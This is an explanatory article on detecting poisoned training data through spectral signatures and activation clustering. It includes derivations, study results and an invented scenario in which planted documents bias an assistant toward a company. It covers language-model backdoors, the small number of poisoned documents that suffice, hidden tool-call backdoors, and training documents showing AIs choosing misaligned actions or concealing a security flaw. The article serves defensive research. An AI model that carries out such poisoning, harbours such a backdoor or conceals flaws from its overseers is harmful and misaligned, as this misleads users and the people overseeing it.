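# Activation and semantic clustering as defenses against poisoned training data

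## What is poisoned training data, and why look for it in groups?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. An attacker adds examples, or alters existing ones, so that the trained model behaves in a way the attacker chose. For example, it may give a wrong answer, show a bias, or obey requests it should refuse. The added or altered examples are called poisoned, and the rest are called clean.

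Developers first train a language model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, most of it from the public web. This stage, called pretraining, exposes the model to poisoning because, as the AI company Anthropic notes, anyone can publish a web page that might end up in the text. In post-training, developers then use smaller, more carefully chosen datasets to teach the model to follow instructions and decline harmful requests.

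Many attacks plant a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The trigger may be an odd string of characters, a phrase, or a small patch in the corner of a picture. Without it the model behaves normally, so ordinary tests tend to miss the backdoor. Some poison has no trigger. For example, poisoned text can make a model favor one brand whenever the subject comes up.

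The defender does have one advantage, which Anthropic also points out, because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned examples first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the trained model. Developers already run web text through filters that score each document separately for language and quality, but Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that nobody designed those filters to detect planted content. A poisoned document that reads well will pass. Often no single example contains anything objectionable, but an attacker who wants many examples to have the same effect on the model has to give them something in common, and a defender can search for that across the whole set.

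### Representation, grouping and decision rule

A neural network processes an input, such as a photograph or an essay, layer by layer, turning it into lists of numbers along the way. A representation is the vector, or list of numbers, that a model uses to encode an input, and activations are representations read from a network's layers. Inputs that the network treats alike tend to get similar vectors, so the distance between two vectors roughly measures how alike the inputs are to that network.

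An embedding is also a vector, but it comes from a general-purpose text encoder that never trained on the suspect data. A model that trained on poison may encode the trigger strongly, because the trigger helped it predict the answer. The outside encoder's training did not reward encoding the trigger in this way, but the poison has not affected that encoder, and a defender can use it before training anything.

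Clustering means sorting vectors into groups whose members lie closer to one another than to the rest. In k-means, a common method, the user picks the number of groups and the algorithm places a center for each. It assigns every vector to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of the vectors assigned to it, and repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing.

Every defense that looks for poison in groups has three parts:

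- a representation, which fixes what "similar" means;
- a way of grouping, which picks out examples that belong together;
- a decision rule, the test that says whether a group, once found, is poison.

Each part can fail even if the other two work. If the representation scatters the poisoned examples among the clean ones, no grouping method will recover them. The grouping may also split the data by a harmless difference, such as whether photographs were taken indoors or outdoors. K-means returns as many groups as the user asks for, whether or not anyone has tampered with the data, so the decision rule has to determine whether any of them is poisoned. For example, fifty nearly identical articles could be a planted campaign or a press release that fifty newspapers printed.

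The two classic methods, spectral signatures and activation clustering, both date from 2018 and represent each training example by the suspect classifier's own activations. A newer idea is to have a language model write down what each document claims and then to cluster the claims.

### A mislabelled image and a document about an AI

The 2018 methods were developed for image classifiers, which sort pictures into fixed classes. Suppose an attacker takes some photographs of dogs, pastes a small yellow square into the corner of each, and labels them "cat". A model trained on them learns to call anything with a yellow square a cat. This kind of poison is fairly easy to find because the label contradicts the picture and the same square appears in every poisoned example. All the poison is also in one class, so the defender can go through the data a class at a time and check whether the "cats" fall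 into two groups.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reprints parts of two documents. One is a pitch for a film in which an AI monitor in a data center chooses transparency over deception. The other is a news feature about an AI monitor that finds a security flaw in another AI's code and keeps silent. Researchers had language models write both, along with millions of others, to see how training on such documents affects a model.

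Neither document has a label that could be wrong, since pretraining text has no classes. Neither contains a trigger. Fiction and journalism about misbehaving AI systems are ordinary things to find on the web, and nothing in the wording of the news feature marks it as planted. What it might teach lies in how its AI character behaves, and a lecture transcript or a textbook chapter could teach the same thing in quite different words. (Models can even infer facts that no document states.)

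### Do such documents change a model?

The documents come from *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters (a network's adjustable numbers) from scratch and varied only the training text about AI. Each model was trained on 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of better-quality material in a second stage called midtraining. One model got this text unchanged, and a second got it with most discussion of AI removed. Two more got the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AIs chose badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

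The test had 4,174 questions. Each put the model in a situation and offered two actions, one of them misaligned, meaning that it served the AI's own survival, power or goals against the wishes of the people in charge. The team drew 2,671 questions from articles, essays and podcasts about AI safety, and generated roughly 2,800 documents of each kind for each of these questions. The other 1,503 came from a textbook, and the team wrote no documents for them, so they show whether what the model learned carries over to situations that the synthetic documents did not target.

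| What the model read | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, held-out textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus badly behaved AIs throughout | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus well-behaved AIs throughout | 9% | 6% |
| Unfiltered, plus badly behaved AIs in midtraining only | 67% | 60% |
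| Unfiltered, plus badly behaved AIs in a short final stage only | 73.5% | 68% |

Millions of documents about badly behaved AIs, spread throughout training, produced a rise of six points. The rise did not generalize to the held-out textbook questions, where the model scored 40%, the same as the model that had never seen the documents. As an attack, this would achieve little for so many documents. The last two rows show a more worrying result. When similar documents were added only late in training, in about a tenth of the quantity, the increase was several times larger and extended to the held-out questions.

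Post-training reduced these differences but did not remove them. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action on 34% of the article questions, and the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs did so on 9%. The model trained throughout on text about badly behaved AIs did better than the unfiltered model, at 21%, but the two trained on such text late still did worse, at 42% and 43%.

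The filtering result matters for defense because it shows that judging documents one at a time can remove many harmless ones. Tice and colleagues used a keyword blocklist that removed any document containing a term such as "OpenAI" or "HAL 9000", or combining a word like "robot" with a word like "dangerous". They tuned the list to catch all 230 hand-labelled documents about AIs or other non-human minds in conflict with people, and accepted many false alarms in exchange. The list flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data, including a news report on a public meeting about military ethics at Carnegie Mellon University. The team considers the method probably unsuitable for production. Because a list like this detects a topic, it can't separate planted documents from everything else written on that topic.

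It is unclear how far these results extend to larger models with fuller post-training. When OpenAI trained a model similar to its o4-mini on the same documents, the effects tended to disappear after post-training for reasoning, and tests in chat and agent settings showed no consistent difference between good and bad documents. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) taught a 110-billion-parameter model about fictional AI dispatchers who follow a charter instead of maximizing profit. The model then followed the charter 90% of the time, but this fell to 13% when the team made 164 of its 8,192 later fine-tuning examples favor profit. However, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical later fine-tuning could adopt different values depending on which documents about their intended character they had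 been trained on beforehand. Documents about an AI can therefore steer a model, and later training can undo the steering, sometimes with few examples. A defender who suspects poison can't rely on later training to remove its effects, since that training may not contradict what the poison taught.

### How few documents are enough?

A backdoor can need far fewer documents than the millions Tice and colleagues used. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, increasing the amount of text in proportion to model size. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. One hundred documents were too few to implant the backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest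 models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

Before this, researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the data, which would make large models hard to poison. In these experiments, whether an attack worked depended on the number of poisoned samples and hardly at all on their percentage. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data.

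The figure of 250 should not be treated as a general threshold. Gibberish is about the simplest behavior one could plant, and the team did not test whether the pretraining backdoor survives realistic post-training. In *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors that make AI agents issue hidden tool calls, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned fine-tuning examples. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a more complex behavior through pretraining. In their single run with 2,500 documents, the trigger worked on only 1.4% of prompts.

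Even a few thousand poisoned documents are a tiny fraction of a web-scale corpus. This is especially a problem for group-based defenses, because the poisoned examples must form a cluster large enough to detect. The poison fraction, written ε, is the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of examples in the set being examined, which need not be the whole corpus. With images, the defender examines one class at a time, and the attacker's hundred altered dog images make up a much larger share of the "cat" class than of the full collection. Web text has no classes, so the defender has to find another way to divide it into subsets small enough for the poison to be detectable.

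### An invented example: Orin and Halden

A made-up case will make the methods easier to compare. A developer has a training corpus of one million documents and plans to release the model as an assistant named Orin. An attacker has planted 250 documents that suggest Orin favors a company named Halden. The attack uses no trigger, and the attacker hopes the finished assistant will behave as the documents describe.

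Some of the 250 documents are blunt, such as a forum post that says Orin always recommends Halden. Others only hint at it. In one short story, a buyer asks Orin about three suppliers, and Orin gives two of them a line each and Halden a warm paragraph. A few documents mention only Halden's products and never name the company. A reviewer reading the documents one at a time would find hardly any of them suspicious.

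The closest measured parallel is an experiment by Graf and colleagues with text that praised one real company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When this text made up 0.001% of the training tokens, a 1.3-billion-parameter model's preference for the praised company rose from 52.5% to 63.7%. After instruction tuning, a form of post-training, the preference was only about 2 points higher than a clean model's. That text described the companies, whereas Orin's documents describe an assistant, as those of Tice and colleagues did. It is unknown whether 250 of them would be enough to sway a real model, and the example assumes that the developer does not want to take the risk.

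Across the whole corpus, ε is 250 in 1,000,000, or 0.025%. If the developer draws 1,000 documents at random, there is a 78% chance that none of them are poisoned. If the developer instead pulls out every document that names Halden, and 200 of those 2,000 documents are planted, ε in the smaller set is 10%. That is four hundred times higher, and a cluster might be visible. The other 50 planted documents, which never name the company, are still in the corpus.

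## How do spectral signatures find poisoned examples?

Dividing the data into smaller sets raises ε, but the defender must still pick the poisoned examples out of each set. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed a way to do this for image classifiers. They found that a trained network's representations of the poisoned images in a class tend to lie to one side of its representations of the clean ones, all in roughly the same direction. This stretches the class along one line, and the extra variance along that line is the spectral signature. (The name comes from the spectrum of a matrix, a list of numbers that measure how widely data spread in different directions.)

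### The algorithm

The defender starts with a labelled training set and an upper limit on how many poisoned examples it might contain. The steps are:

1. Train the network on the whole suspect dataset, poison included.
2. Take one class, such as every picture labelled "cat", and record the network's representation of each picture at one of its later layers.
3. Average these vectors and subtract the average from each of them, so that the class is centered on zero.
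4. Stack the centered vectors as the rows of a matrix and find its top right singular vector, v. This is the direction in which the class is most spread out.
5. Give each example a score. Project its centered vector onto v, which measures how far the example lies from the average in that direction, and square the result.
6. Remove the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the assumed number of poisoned ones.
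7. Do the same for every other class, then train a new network from scratch on the remaining data.

The score of example xᵢ is τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̂)·v)², where R(xᵢ) is its representation and R̂ is the class average. The projection is squared because poisoned examples may lie on either side of the average along v. The factor of 1.5 allows for some clean examples scoring higher than poisoned ones.

The defender removes the same number of examples from every class, clean or poisoned, without testing whether it contains poison. A defender who allows for 500 poisoned images in a dataset with ten classes will remove 750 from each, or 7,500 in total, and at least 7,000 of those will be clean. The number removed also depends on a guess about ε. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) argue that real defenders are unlikely to know the poisoning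 rate. In two thirds of the attack scenarios they tested on models of program code, the usual settings were not the best.

### Why poison stretches a class

Suppose a class has 95 clean examples and 5 poisoned ones. Along the line that joins the averages of the two groups, the clean examples scatter around 0 with a variance of 1, and the poisoned ones scatter around 10 with the same variance. The average of all 100 is then 0.5. An example's score is its squared distance from this average along the line, so a clean example scores 1.25 on average (0.5² plus the variance of 1), and a poisoned one scores about 91. The variance of the whole class along this line is the average of all 100 scores, which is 5.75. If neither group has a variance above 1 in any other direction, the top singular vector will point almost exactly along this line, and the five poisoned examples will have much higher scores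 than nearly all the rest.

The general version uses covariance matrices. The covariance matrix of a set of vectors contains its variance in every direction. Write Σ_D for the covariance of the clean examples, Σ_W for that of the poisoned ones, and Δ for the difference between the two means. The covariance of the mixture is

Σ_F = (1−ε)Σ_D + εΣ_W + ε(1−ε)ΔΔᵀ

The first two terms average the spread within each group. The third term arises only because the groups' means differ, and it adds variance only in the direction of Δ, by ε(1−ε) times the squared distance between the means. In the invented class, this is 0.05 × 0.95 × 100 = 4.75. Adding the groups' own variance of 1 gives a total of 5.75 in that direction.

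The factor ε(1−ε) comes from the position of the overall mean, which is ε times Δ from the clean mean and (1−ε) times Δ from the poisoned mean. Squaring these distances, weighting each by its group's share of the examples, and adding them gives ε(1−ε)Δ². When ε is small, the factor is almost equal to ε, so halving the number of poisoned examples roughly halves the extra variance.

### How far apart must the two groups be?

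Tran and colleagues prove that the clean and poisoned examples are "ε-spectrally separable" if the squared distance between the two groups' means is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. This means that, for some threshold distance from the overall mean, measured along v, less than a fraction ε of the clean examples lie beyond the threshold and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned examples lie within it.

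The proof first shows that v points roughly toward the poison. Because v is the direction of greatest variance, the class varies at least as much along v as along Δ, where the variance is at least ε(1−ε) times the squared distance between the means. Spread within the groups accounts for at most σ² of the variance along v. The rest must come from the gap between the two means along v, and under the lemma's condition, the square of that gap is at least two thirds of the full squared distance.

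The second part uses Chebyshev's inequality. For a distribution of any shape, at most a fraction σ²/t² of the examples lie farther than t from their mean. Setting t to σ/√ε makes this fraction equal to ε, so all but a fraction ε of each group lie within σ/√ε of the group's mean. It remains to check that a threshold fits between these ranges.

At ε = 5%, the lemma requires the clean and poisoned means to be √120 × σ, or about 11σ, apart. Along v, the gap between them is then at least 9.9σ. At that minimum, the overall mean is about 0.5σ from the clean mean and 9.5σ from the poisoned mean. All but 5% of each group lie within 4.5σ of their own mean, so nearly all clean examples are within about 5σ of the overall mean and nearly all poisoned ones are farther away, and a threshold at 5σ barely separates the two groups.

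(The lemma does not fully justify removing 1.5ε of the class. It allows almost as many clean examples as poisoned ones beyond the threshold, so a cut that was certain to include nearly all the poison would have to be closer to 2ε.)

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Chebyshev's inequality has to cover the worst possible distribution, and most real data have fewer outliers than that. In a bell curve, for instance, only 5% of the examples lie more than about 2σ from the mean, less than half the distance the proof allows for. The mixture formula suggests a more lenient rule of thumb. v points toward the poison only if the poison adds more variance than the clean data already have in the direction where they vary most. If the clean data vary little along Δ, this requires a distance of roughly σ/√ε.

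| Set being examined | ε | Distance that the lemma requires | Rule-of-thumb minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents that name Halden (200 of 2,000 planted) | 10% | 7.7σ | 3.2σ |
| An image class with 5% poison | 5% | 11σ | 4.5σ |
| The whole Orin corpus (250 of 1,000,000 planted) | 0.025% | 155σ | 63σ |

Even under the lenient rule, spectral signatures could find the planted documents in the full corpus only if those documents lay implausibly far from everything else. The method is therefore practical only when at least a few percent of the set is poisoned.

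### The CIFAR-10 experiments

Tran and colleagues tested the algorithm on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. For each attack, they took images from one class, drew a small mark on them (a single pixel, an X or an L), and added them to the training set under another class's label. They added 250 or 500 images, which they call 5% and 10% because they compare them with the 5,000 clean images. These are 4.8% and 9.1% of the enlarged class.

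They then measured how often the network assigned marked test images to the attacker's chosen class, before the removal step and again after retraining. The last column of the table shows how often a network trained only on clean data made the same mistake.

| Target class | Poisoned images added | Attack success before | Poisoned images left after removal | Attack success after retraining | Clean network |
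|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Bird | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Cat | 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Cat | 500 | 92.0% | 0 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Horse | 250 | 99.8% | 0 | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Cat (a different attack) | 250 | 98.6% | 0 | 8.3% | 8.0% |

In every case, retraining reduced the attack's success rate to about that of a clean network. This worked even when the removal step missed some poisoned images. In the first row it missed 57 of the 250, which were too few to install the backdoor again. Accuracy on ordinary test images stayed at about 92% to 93%, so losing so many clean images did little harm on this dataset. The team got similar results with VGG, another type of image network, but for VGG they reported only attacks with 500 poisoned images because 250 often failed to install the backdoor.

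The results are less certain at 250 poisoned images than at 500. When Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment with a one-pixel mark in *SPECTRE*, spectral signatures eliminated the backdoor at 500 poisoned images but left it almost intact at 250, with attack success at 89% before and 88% after. Tran and colleagues also chose to read the layer that, on average, let them remove the most poisoned images. A real defender can't do this without knowing which images are poisoned, although the team reports that many of the later layers worked.

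The singular values show the signature itself. Each one measures the spread of the class in one direction, starting with the widest.

| Images in the class | Largest singular value | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds only | 1,194 | 1,116 | 968 |
| Birds plus marked planes | 1,613 | 1,207 | 1,130 |
| Cats only | 1,017 | 892 | 878 |
| Cats plus marked cars | 1,884 | 1,031 | 914 |

After the poisoning, the largest value rises from 1,194 to 1,613 for the birds and from 1,017 to 1,884 for the cats. The second value for the birds (1,207) is now close to the original largest (1,194), and the third (1,130) is close to the original second (1,116). The cats show the same pattern. The poison seems to have added a new widest direction and moved each of the natural ones down a place, as the mixture formula predicts.

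The same measurements give a rough distance between the groups. Adding 500 marked planes moved the average of the bird class by 6.2. Since the average moves by ε times Δ, and ε is 500/5,500, the planes must have been about 68 units from the birds. Dividing the clean birds' largest singular value by the square root of 5,000 gives a σ of about 17, so the distance was about 4σ. For the cats and cars it was about 5.6σ. Both distances are below the 8.1σ that the lemma requires at this ε, yet Tran and colleagues found a clear separation between the scores of poisoned and clean images. Both do exceed the rule-of-thumb minimum of 3.3σ.

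The lemma also fails to cover these experiments because they have too few examples. It describes whole distributions, and the version for finite samples needs a number of examples that grows as d log n/ε, where d is the number of dimensions and n the number of examples. The CIFAR-10 representations that Hayase and colleagues used have 4,096 dimensions. At ε = 5%, d/ε alone is about 82,000, but a poisoned class has only a little over 5,000 images. The mathematics is best read as an explanation of why the method can work, while the evidence that it does comes from the experiments.

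### Why training on the poison helps

When Tran and colleagues skipped the first round of training and ran the same calculation on the images themselves, the poisoned and clean images overlapped. Photographs of birds differ in pose, background and lighting, and a one-pixel mark adds very little to that variation. The signal was still too weak when the team turned off the random flips and shifts that usually accompany training, which kept the mark in the same place in every image.

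Simpler measurements on the network's representations did not work well either. The length of each vector only partly separated poisoned and clean examples, with a lot of overlap, because length adds up the variation in every direction and the poison shifts the vectors in only one. Projecting the vectors onto a random direction also worked poorly. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically captures only about 1/64 of the distance between the two groups' means. The top singular vector does better because it is the direction in which the data vary most.

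The calculation works only if the shift is large, and Tran and colleagues argue that training makes it large. For example, a poisoned image might show a car with a brown pixel in the middle and have the label "cat". Everything in the picture except the pixel suggests "car", so to fit such examples, the network has to learn to give the pixel enough weight to override the rest. Its later layers come to encode the pixel strongly, and since every poisoned image has the same pixel, their representations all shift in the same direction. *SCRUB-FL* (2026), a defense that still uses spectral signatures, gives the same explanation. As the network learns to associate the trigger with the target label, the poisoned representations become more aligned with one another than with clean ones from the same class.

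This argument is informal because the lemma assumes that the means are far apart, and nobody has proved that training must push them apart. The CIFAR-10 results support the argument, however. Tran and colleagues' main results include eight attacks with 250 poisoned images. Four of these succeeded at least 97% of the time, and in all four the removal step caught every poisoned image. The other four succeeded between 74% and 90% of the time, and the removal step missed between 7 and 57 poisoned images in each, missing more when the attack was weaker. Poison that the network has learned less well is harder to find, though it also does less damage.

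The amplification also depends on the layer. Hayase (2026) explains in *On Internal Interfaces in Machine Learning Systems* that layers near the input have not yet developed the features that distinguish poisoned examples. In layers too close to the output, the network has already mixed those features with the ones it uses to classify natural images, and the signal is lost.

This argument is stronger for mislabeled examples, like the car, than for correctly labeled ones. The network can fit a correctly labeled example without relying on the trigger, so training is less likely to amplify the trigger's signal.

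### Harmless examples that look like outliers

The algorithm removes examples that lie far out along the direction in which the data varies most, and harmless examples can lie there too. Two of the four reviewers of *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (NIPS 2018) raised this problem. One pointed out that a class such as "mammals" might contain bears, dogs and cats. The averages of these groups would differ even without poisoning, so a difference in averages is not by itself a sign of an attack.

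In the published paper, Tran and colleagues ran a test of this kind by merging cats and dogs into a single class called "pets" and adding marked pictures of cars to it. The removal step eliminated every poisoned image in all eight runs, and the attack's success rate fell from at least 90% to at most 0.3%. When they instead labelled marked pets as cars, at most six poisoned images remained after removal in any run, and the attack again stopped working.

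Judging from the first reviewer's reply, the authors had also argued that the ordinary "dog" class already includes animals as different as Great Danes and chihuahuas. The reviewer answered that many breeds fall between those two, so the class is broad but not split into separate groups. After reading the response, the reviewer still rated the paper just below the acceptance threshold, partly because the authors had not considered how an attacker might try to evade the defense.

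The pets test only partly answers the objection. Cats and dogs are both large groups, and training a network to give them the same label does little to make it represent them differently. A small, unusual group would look much more like poison. If a few hundred of the cats wore hats, and the network had learned to treat a hat as strong evidence of a cat, the algorithm might well remove those cats.

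Khaddaj, Leclerc, Mądry and colleagues (2023) built an attack on this idea in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*. They pasted computer-generated hats onto correctly labeled cat pictures in ImageNet, a large image collection, and left the labels unchanged. The trained model was then more likely to answer "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else. A dataset could easily contain pictures like the poisoned ones by chance. The team also showed that some triggers arise without an attacker. The "tennis ball" class in unmodified ImageNet data already makes a model so sensitive to tennis balls that adding one to an unrelated picture can change its answer.

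Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that, without some assumption about the data or the attack, nobody can tell a planted trigger from an ordinary feature. Spectral signatures rely on the assumption that poisoned and clean examples are separated in the network's representations, which they call latent separability. An attacker who knows about the defense can design poison that violates this assumption. The defense can also fail when the assumption holds. If a harmless group of examples adds more variance to the class than the poison does, v will point toward that group, and the examples removed to fill the quota will be mostly clean.

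## How does activation clustering find them?

Spectral signatures remove the same number of examples from every class, including classes with no poison in them. Activation clustering also reads the suspect network's representations one class at a time, but it adds a test for whether a class contains poison at all. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, split each class into two groups and then test whether one of them is poison. The steps are:

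1. Train the network on the whole suspect dataset.
2. Run every training example through the network and record the activations of its last hidden layer, the one just before the output.
3. Sort these vectors by class.
4. Within each class, reduce every vector to about ten numbers.
5. Split the class into two groups with k-means.
6. Apply a decision rule to the two groups.

The fourth step reduces the number of dimensions because distances become less informative in very high dimensions, where a point's nearest and farthest neighbors are almost equally far away. Chen and colleagues use independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions along which the data vary as independently of one another as possible. It worked better for them than principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of greatest variance. (The first of these directions is the v that spectral signatures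 use.) Using six, ten or fourteen components gave about the same results.

### The same label for different reasons

In one of their tests, Chen and colleagues added a small sticky note to pictures of stop signs and labelled them as speed limits. The trained network gives these poisoned pictures the same label as ordinary speed-limit signs. The activations that lead to that label should differ, because the network detects a stop sign with a note on it in the poisoned pictures and the features of a speed-limit sign in the ordinary ones.

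Chen and colleagues also suggest why the difference should be large. The network must represent ordinary stop signs and ordinary speed-limit signs differently to tell them apart, and a stop sign with a note on it mostly looks like a stop sign. Training doesn't force the network to separate one kind of speed-limit sign from another, because they share a label.

As with spectral signatures, the explanation is weaker for correctly labelled poison, such as the cats with planted hats, because these images have no other class to resemble.

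### How well the groups match the poison

The main test used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Chen and colleagues inverted a few pixels in the corner of some images and labelled each as the next digit up, so a marked 3 was labelled "4". With 10% of each class poisoned, activation clustering sorted 99.97% of the images correctly. Clustering the raw images sorted only 58.6% correctly, which is worse than calling every image clean (90%). With 33% poisoned, clustering the raw images reached 90.8%, so using the network's activations seems to help most when less of the data is poisoned.

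Activation clustering sorted every road sign and movie review correctly. But the road-sign tests used poison rates of 15% or more, because the team could not get the backdoor to work at 10% or less.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether k-means still works when a class is naturally varied. They merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with marked 4s, 5s and 6s. K-means separated poisoned from clean images with 99.9% accuracy, rather than splitting the class by digit or the poison by its source. It reached 100% accuracy on a class of warning signs, including pedestrian crossings, merging lanes and traffic lights, that was poisoned with both stop signs and speed limit signs.

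These tests varied the pictures but apparently not the trigger, since Chen and colleagues describe only one for each dataset. They show that the method can cope with poison from several sources when a common mark ties it together. Poison without such a mark is harder. Improta (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, replaced secure code with insecure code in some training examples and added no trigger. Even with 20% of the data poisoned, activation clustering reached an F1 score of at most 0.40. (F1 combines the share of poison caught with the share of flagged examples that really are poison, and a perfect detector scores 1.)

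*Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Detection* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2020) found that when the poison lies close to the clean data in a varied class, k-means tends to divide the class along its natural subgroups, and that the defender may then discard close to half of the clean images.

### Two groups from any class

K-means splits every class in two, poisoned or not, and looks for the split that most reduces the average squared distance from each example to its group's center. Splitting off the poison reduces that average by ε(1−ε)Δ², where Δ is now the distance between the clean and poisoned means. The poison adds the same amount to the variance in the spectral method. Cutting a bell-shaped clean group through the middle reduces the average by about 0.64σ², where σ is the group's standard deviation in its widest direction.

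In a clean class, the cut through the middle is the best split available, so the groups come out at roughly equal sizes. In a poisoned class, k-means will favor the poison only if ε(1−ε)Δ² is greater than about 0.64σ². At ε = 10%, this requires the two means to be about 2.7σ apart, and at 2% about 5.7σ. (The calculation assumes that the reduction step preserves distances, which PCA roughly does and ICA does not.)

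Schulth, Berghoff and Neu (2022), in *Detecting Backdoor Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Heatmap Clustering*, measured the effect on German road signs by putting a small sticker on 50 km/h signs and labelling them as 80 km/h. The backdoor worked every time, even with the lowest share of poisoned data.

| Poison share of the class | Poisoned images caught | Clean images wrongly flagged |
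|---|---|---|
| 33% | 90.8% | 3.3% |
| 15% | 99.3% | 27.5% |
| 10% | 96.2% | 13.8% |
| 5% | 20.7% | 40.1% |
| 2% | 0% | 46.0% |

When 2% of the images were poisoned, k-means split the clean images into two nearly equal groups and left all of the poison in the larger one. *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* (2023) likewise attributes activation clustering's weakness at low poison shares to k-means, which works poorly when groups differ greatly in size.

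### Three decision rules

Chen and colleagues proposed three rules for deciding whether a group is poison, and tried each on clean and poisoned versions of the same classes. These are some of their results:

| Class | Smaller group (clean / poisoned) | Silhouette score (clean / poisoned) | Reclassification score (clean / poisoned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 0 | 47% / 15% | 0.08 / 0.21 | 15.18 / 0.01 |
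| Digit 4 | 30% / 15% | 0.09 / 0.22 | 15.47 / 0 |
| Digits 7, 8 and 9 merged | 30% / 15% | 0.11 / 0.15 | 23.74 / 0.01 |
| Speed-limit signs | 37% / 15% | 0.11 / 0.13 | 3.54 / 0.13 |
| Warning signs | 45% / 29% | 0.09 / 0.09 | 5.83 / 0 |
| Negative movie reviews | 44% / 9% | 0.07 / 0.30 | 315.5 / 0.01 |

**Relative size.** If the defender believes that an attacker can poison at most some percentage of a class, any group at or below that percentage is suspect. This takes little computation, but the defender has to guess ε, as with spectral signatures. The poisoned warning signs split 29/71 and two clean digit classes split 30/70, which leaves hardly any room for a threshold between them. An attacker can also evade the rule by adding more poison.

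The **silhouette score** measures how well two groups describe the data. For each example, let a be its average distance to the rest of its own group and b its average distance to the other group. The example's score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, and the silhouette score is the average over all examples. It is close to 1 when the groups are tight and far apart, and close to 0 when they overlap. Chen and colleagues suggest treating a class as poisoned if its score is above a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15, and using trusted clean data to set the threshold if any is available.

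This rule fails on the warning signs at any threshold, even though k-means had separated their poison perfectly, because the class scored 0.09 both with and without poison. The class is so varied that its groups are probably loose even when they are correct.

The suggested threshold doesn't transfer well to other data either. Xiang and colleagues trained four types of network on clean CIFAR-10 images, and their highest silhouette scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.52, so a threshold of 0.15 would have produced false alarms for every type. On the type with the highest scores, the silhouette test missed more than half of the attacks, and lowering the threshold to catch more of them would have produced more false alarms.

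Using both rules together does not remove these errors. By default, the software described in TrojanVision's *training_filtering* flags a group if the silhouette score is above 0.1 and the group makes up less than 35% of its class. On the figures in the table, these settings would miss the poisoned warning signs and flag the clean class of merged digits.

In **exclusionary reclassification**, the defender removes one group, trains a new network on everything else, and uses it to classify the removed examples. If the group is clean, the new network's predictions should mostly match the labels. If the group is poison, the new network hasn't learned the trigger, so it should classify a stop sign with a note on it as a stop sign. The score is the number of removed examples classified as their own label divided by the number classified as the most common other label. The defender treats the group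 as poison if the score is below 1.

This rule made no mistakes in Chen and colleagues' tests, where poisoned groups scored at most 0.13 and clean groups at least 3.54. The rule also identifies which class the poison came from, so the defender can correct the labels instead of discarding the examples. On MNIST, continuing to train the network on the relabelled images repaired it in 14 passes over them, while training from scratch took 80 passes over the full dataset.

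Exclusionary reclassification is slow because a dataset with K classes has 2K groups to test, and each test means training another network. Chen and colleagues released their method in IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, and according to its *art.defences.detector.poison* documentation, a faster rule can first pick out suspicious groups to recheck this way. Exclusionary reclassification also needs a fairly pure group, as Xiang and colleagues point out, because any poison left in the training data will teach the new network the same trigger. It also needs the poisoned examples to have wrong labels. A new network would presumably classify the cats with planted hats as cats, matching their labels, so the test would clear them.

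### Describing a group in words

A defender may want to look at a suspicious group before deleting it. For images, Chen and colleagues averaged the pictures in each group or tiled them into a mosaic. If the images labeled "speed limit" in a group are all stop signs with notes on them, the mosaic makes the poisoning obvious. Text is harder to take in at a glance, so they had a program describe each group in a few words.

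They took positive movie reviews, added the signature "travelerthehorse" to the end of each, and labelled them negative. Activation clustering split the negative class into groups of 4,798 and 479 reviews. The team then used latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that finds sets of words that often occur together, to extract two topics of six words from each group. To bring out the differences between the groups, they excluded words common throughout the dataset.

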